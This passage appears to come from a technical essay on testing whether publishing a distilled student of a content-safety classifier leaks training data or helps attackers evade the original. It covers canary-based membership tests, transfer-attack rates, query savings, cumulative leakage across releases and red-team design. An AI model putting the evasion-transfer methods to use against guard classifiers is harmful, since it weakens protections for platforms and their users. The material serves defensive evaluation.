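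To apply this to distillation, a laboratory would plant canaries in copies of the teacher, distil a student from each copy and attack the students. This requires training 64 teachers and 64 students, so it may be practical only with smaller versions of both. The unrelated public classifier serves as a check because it never saw the canaries. If an attack on it identifies clearly more than 0.1% of them, the attack is detecting something other than membership.

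Some of this leak may exist before the release. If the teacher returns scores, outsiders can run a membership test on it directly. Jagielski and colleagues note in their study of distillation that someone who copies a model through queries can also run the test on the copy. The laboratory should let the query group try both methods.

**Usefulness** is how much better the student works for outsiders than what they already have. The laboratory could ask several small platforms to test the student and the best public classifier on their own recent comments, and record the share of harmful comments each classifier catches at the same false-positive rate. The comments should be recent because public benchmarks can overstate a classifier's accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that every guard model it tested was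 less accurate on newly written prompts than on public ones. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points, and one model's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 24.1%.

A public classifier as accurate as the student on these comments would be a good control, but the laboratory would then have less reason to publish the student. If no public classifier comes close, the student is more useful but harder to match with a control. The laboratory could then test whether attacks transfer better from the more accurate of several weaker public classifiers. If they do, part of the student's higher transfer rate probably comes from its accuracy. That part still counts as added leakage, because attackers don't yet have a public classifier that accurate.

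### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory runs the test and gets the results in this table. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Query group | Control group | Student group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the teacher, ordinary inputs | No surrogate | 95% | 96% |
| Agreement with the teacher, borderline inputs | No surrogate | 60% | 80% |
| Transfer rate | No surrogate | 12% | 30% |
| Queries per evasion | 25 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
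| Members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Harmful comments caught at a 1% false-positive rate | No classifier | 70% | 74% |

The control and student groups each collected 500 altered messages that fooled their own classifier. The teacher missed 60 of the control group's messages and 150 of the student group's, a difference of 18 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

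√(0.12 × 0.88 / 500 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 500) ≈ 0.025,

and 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% interval of about 13 to 23 points. The student clearly helps attackers more than the public classifier does.

That interval assumes 500 independent messages. If the testers had found only 50 different tricks and made ten versions of each, and the versions of a trick mostly succeeded or failed together, the effective sample size would be closer to 50. The interval would then run from about 2 to 34 points. Testers should record which messages use the same trick.

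The saving in queries looks much smaller when the student is compared with the control group. The student saves 87% of the queries that the query group needed, but only 60% of those that the control group needed. The laboratory would be responsible for the 60% saving.

Needing fewer queries helps an attacker most when the operator closes accounts. If an account loses access after three flags and each attempt is independent, the attacker gets at least one message through before losing access with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the transfer rate. This probability is 32% with the public classifier and 66% with the student.

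### From results to a decision

The laboratory should set its limits before it sees the results, when it is less tempted to move them. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that thresholds on measured effectiveness allow transparent decisions about deployment and access. But there are no standard thresholds. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective.

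Suppose the teacher in the example protects the laboratory's own forum, where people post 10,000 disguised insults a month. If they all practised on the public classifier, 1,200 insults would get through, and if they all practised on the student, 3,000 would. Releasing the student would let through at most 1,800 more insults a month, and probably far fewer, since most people who insult strangers don't test their wording on a classifier first. If 50 small forums adopted the student and each caught 200 more insults a month, together they would remove 10,000 more, so the laboratory should probably publish.

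The same leak could lead to a different answer if users gained less. If those forums could already catch nearly as many insults with the public classifier, the student might remove only a few hundred more a month. The laboratory would then have made its own forum easier to attack for little benefit.

Now suppose the teacher blocks requests for help with biological weapons. One success may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the release would roughly double an attacker's chance of succeeding with each account. Catching 74% of harmful requests instead of 70% wouldn't justify that increase. The laboratory could give approved organisations access to the student through an interface, or train another student with human labels and a different base model and repeat the test.

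For harms this serious, the laboratory should also require evidence that the leak is small. Failing to find a difference doesn't show this. If both transfer rates had been 12%, the 95% interval for the difference with 500 messages per group would still have run from −4 to +4 points, so the student's true rate could have been 4 points higher than the control's. Ruling out an increase of 2 points would take about 2,000 messages per group.

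A single teacher may also protect several products with different thresholds and rules for closing accounts. GovAI recommends reporting on each major deployment separately because the same model can have different safeguards in each. Publishing a student might add little risk to a product that closes accounts quickly but much more to one that allows unlimited attempts.

### Weak testers and misleading averages

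If the testers are less capable than real attackers, the student will look safer than it is. Aerni and colleagues re-examined five methods of protecting training data and found that earlier tests had underestimated the leak by an order of magnitude. One method trained the student only on synthetic images that a generator had made with the teacher's help. These images looked little like the private ones, but the student still revealed which private images the teacher had been trained on.

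Clymer and colleagues recommend that red-teamers be more competent on average than the attackers they represent, and that they have comparable resources and strong incentives to succeed. AISI recommends having third parties gather or assess the evidence. Third-party involvement is especially important for a release test, because a laboratory that wants to publish has an interest in finding no leak.

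The laboratory can check its testers by giving a few of them the teacher's own weights. If they can't find evasions even then, their failure with the student is little evidence of how much the student leaks. This check is also part of the synthesis, but it follows the common practice of testing a defence against someone who knows everything about it.

An average can hide a serious leak even when the testers are good. When Aerni and colleagues attacked an ordinary image classifier at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they identified training images 4% of the time on average, but identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. They needed 20,000 models to measure each image separately. With canaries, they got nearly the same worst-case rate using 64 models. Testing the 500 most exposed real images would have given only 63%, because few images were as exposed as the most exposed one.

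They illustrate the problem with a program that reveals whether one person's record is in the training data and nothing about anyone else. With 50,000 records, this adds at most 0.002 percentage points to the average true-positive rate, so the program would pass an ordinary test while completely exposing that person.

Transfer rates also need to be broken down by language. In the example, 440 of the student group's messages might have been in English and 60 in Yoruba. If 96 of the English messages and 54 of the Yoruba ones got past the teacher, the transfer rate would be 22% in English and 90% in Yoruba, although the overall rate was 30%.

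### Several releases together

A laboratory that publishes a new student every few months also has to measure what the students reveal together. Suppose it publishes the average toxicity of 1,000 private messages, 0.200, then adds ten messages and publishes the new average, 0.206. Either average alone reveals little about any one message, but together they show that the total rose from 200 to 208.06, so the ten new messages average about 0.81 and are probably abusive.

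*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in classifiers. On one set of clothing images, seeing a model before and after an update raised the accuracy of the paper's membership test from 52% to 79%. *Timing is Everything* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used the outputs of successive versions to infer when an example entered or left the training data. An attacker with a series of students might be able to estimate when the laboratory had learned about a particular jailbreak.

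The versions don't have to do the same job. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, proved that another model trained on the same data never reduces the best possible attacker's advantage. In one experiment, the AUC of their membership attack rose from 0.66 with three models to 0.78 with six. If k models each leak the same amount, and the leaks of every pair have correlation ρ, their formula for how much the combination amplifies the leak becomes

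k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For four models, this is 1.6 when ρ is 0.5 and 3.1 when ρ is 0.1. Four students that detect different kinds of harm could therefore reveal more about shared private examples than four versions of one student. Huang and colleagues trained their models directly on the shared data, so students that learn only from a teacher's outputs would probably reveal less.

*DPolicy* (2025) warns that attackers can easily combine membership tests on separately released models, and proposes managing the privacy risk of all releases together. To measure that risk, a laboratory can plant canaries at a known update and examine the whole series of versions. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) shows that the versions just before and just after the update are the most revealing. A canary's signal in the final version weakens as more training data accumulates.

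Michel and colleagues turn the attack's results into a minimum for ε, the limit in differential privacy. If δ is small enough to ignore, one of their bounds is

ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

An attack that identified 5% of canaries at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would show that ε was at least ln 50, or about 3.9, though a real audit would also allow for sampling error in both rates. If the laboratory had promised ε = 1 across all its releases, it would know that something had gone wrong.

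Evasions can also build up across versions. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) defines compound transferability as the success of attacks that use every leaked version of a model against its replacement. It reports that retraining on the same data from a different random start, or in a different order, tends to produce models that still share many weaknesses. A laboratory should therefore give its student group every student it has already published as well as the new one. The control group should still receive only classifiers from other organisations, so that the difference between the groups shows the total leak.

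### Weights cannot be recalled

Clymer and colleagues designed their plan for assistants that a developer serves through an interface. The developer keeps testing after launch. If the estimated risk approaches the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the assistant. In their example, the developer has a month to do this. A laboratory that has published a student can still strengthen the teacher, but it can't restrict access to the student.

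The release test therefore has to cover what people might do with the weights later. They can fine-tune the student, for instance, so the student group should fine-tune it too. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not survive fine-tuning. Leaving dangerous material out of a student's training text might have the same weakness.

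Publishing the weights is irreversible, so the laboratory can also first offer the student through an interface for a few months and invite outsiders to attack it. If they find problems, the laboratory can still withdraw the model, although testers without the weights could miss some.

Before publishing the weights, the laboratory should have a replacement for the teacher ready, preferably one with a different base model and newly labelled data. It can run the test on the replacement too. If the student's transfer rate to the current teacher is 30% but its rate to the replacement is no higher than the control's, the laboratory can switch to the replacement when attackers start using the student. If the rate is 30% to both, switching would do little to undo the leak.
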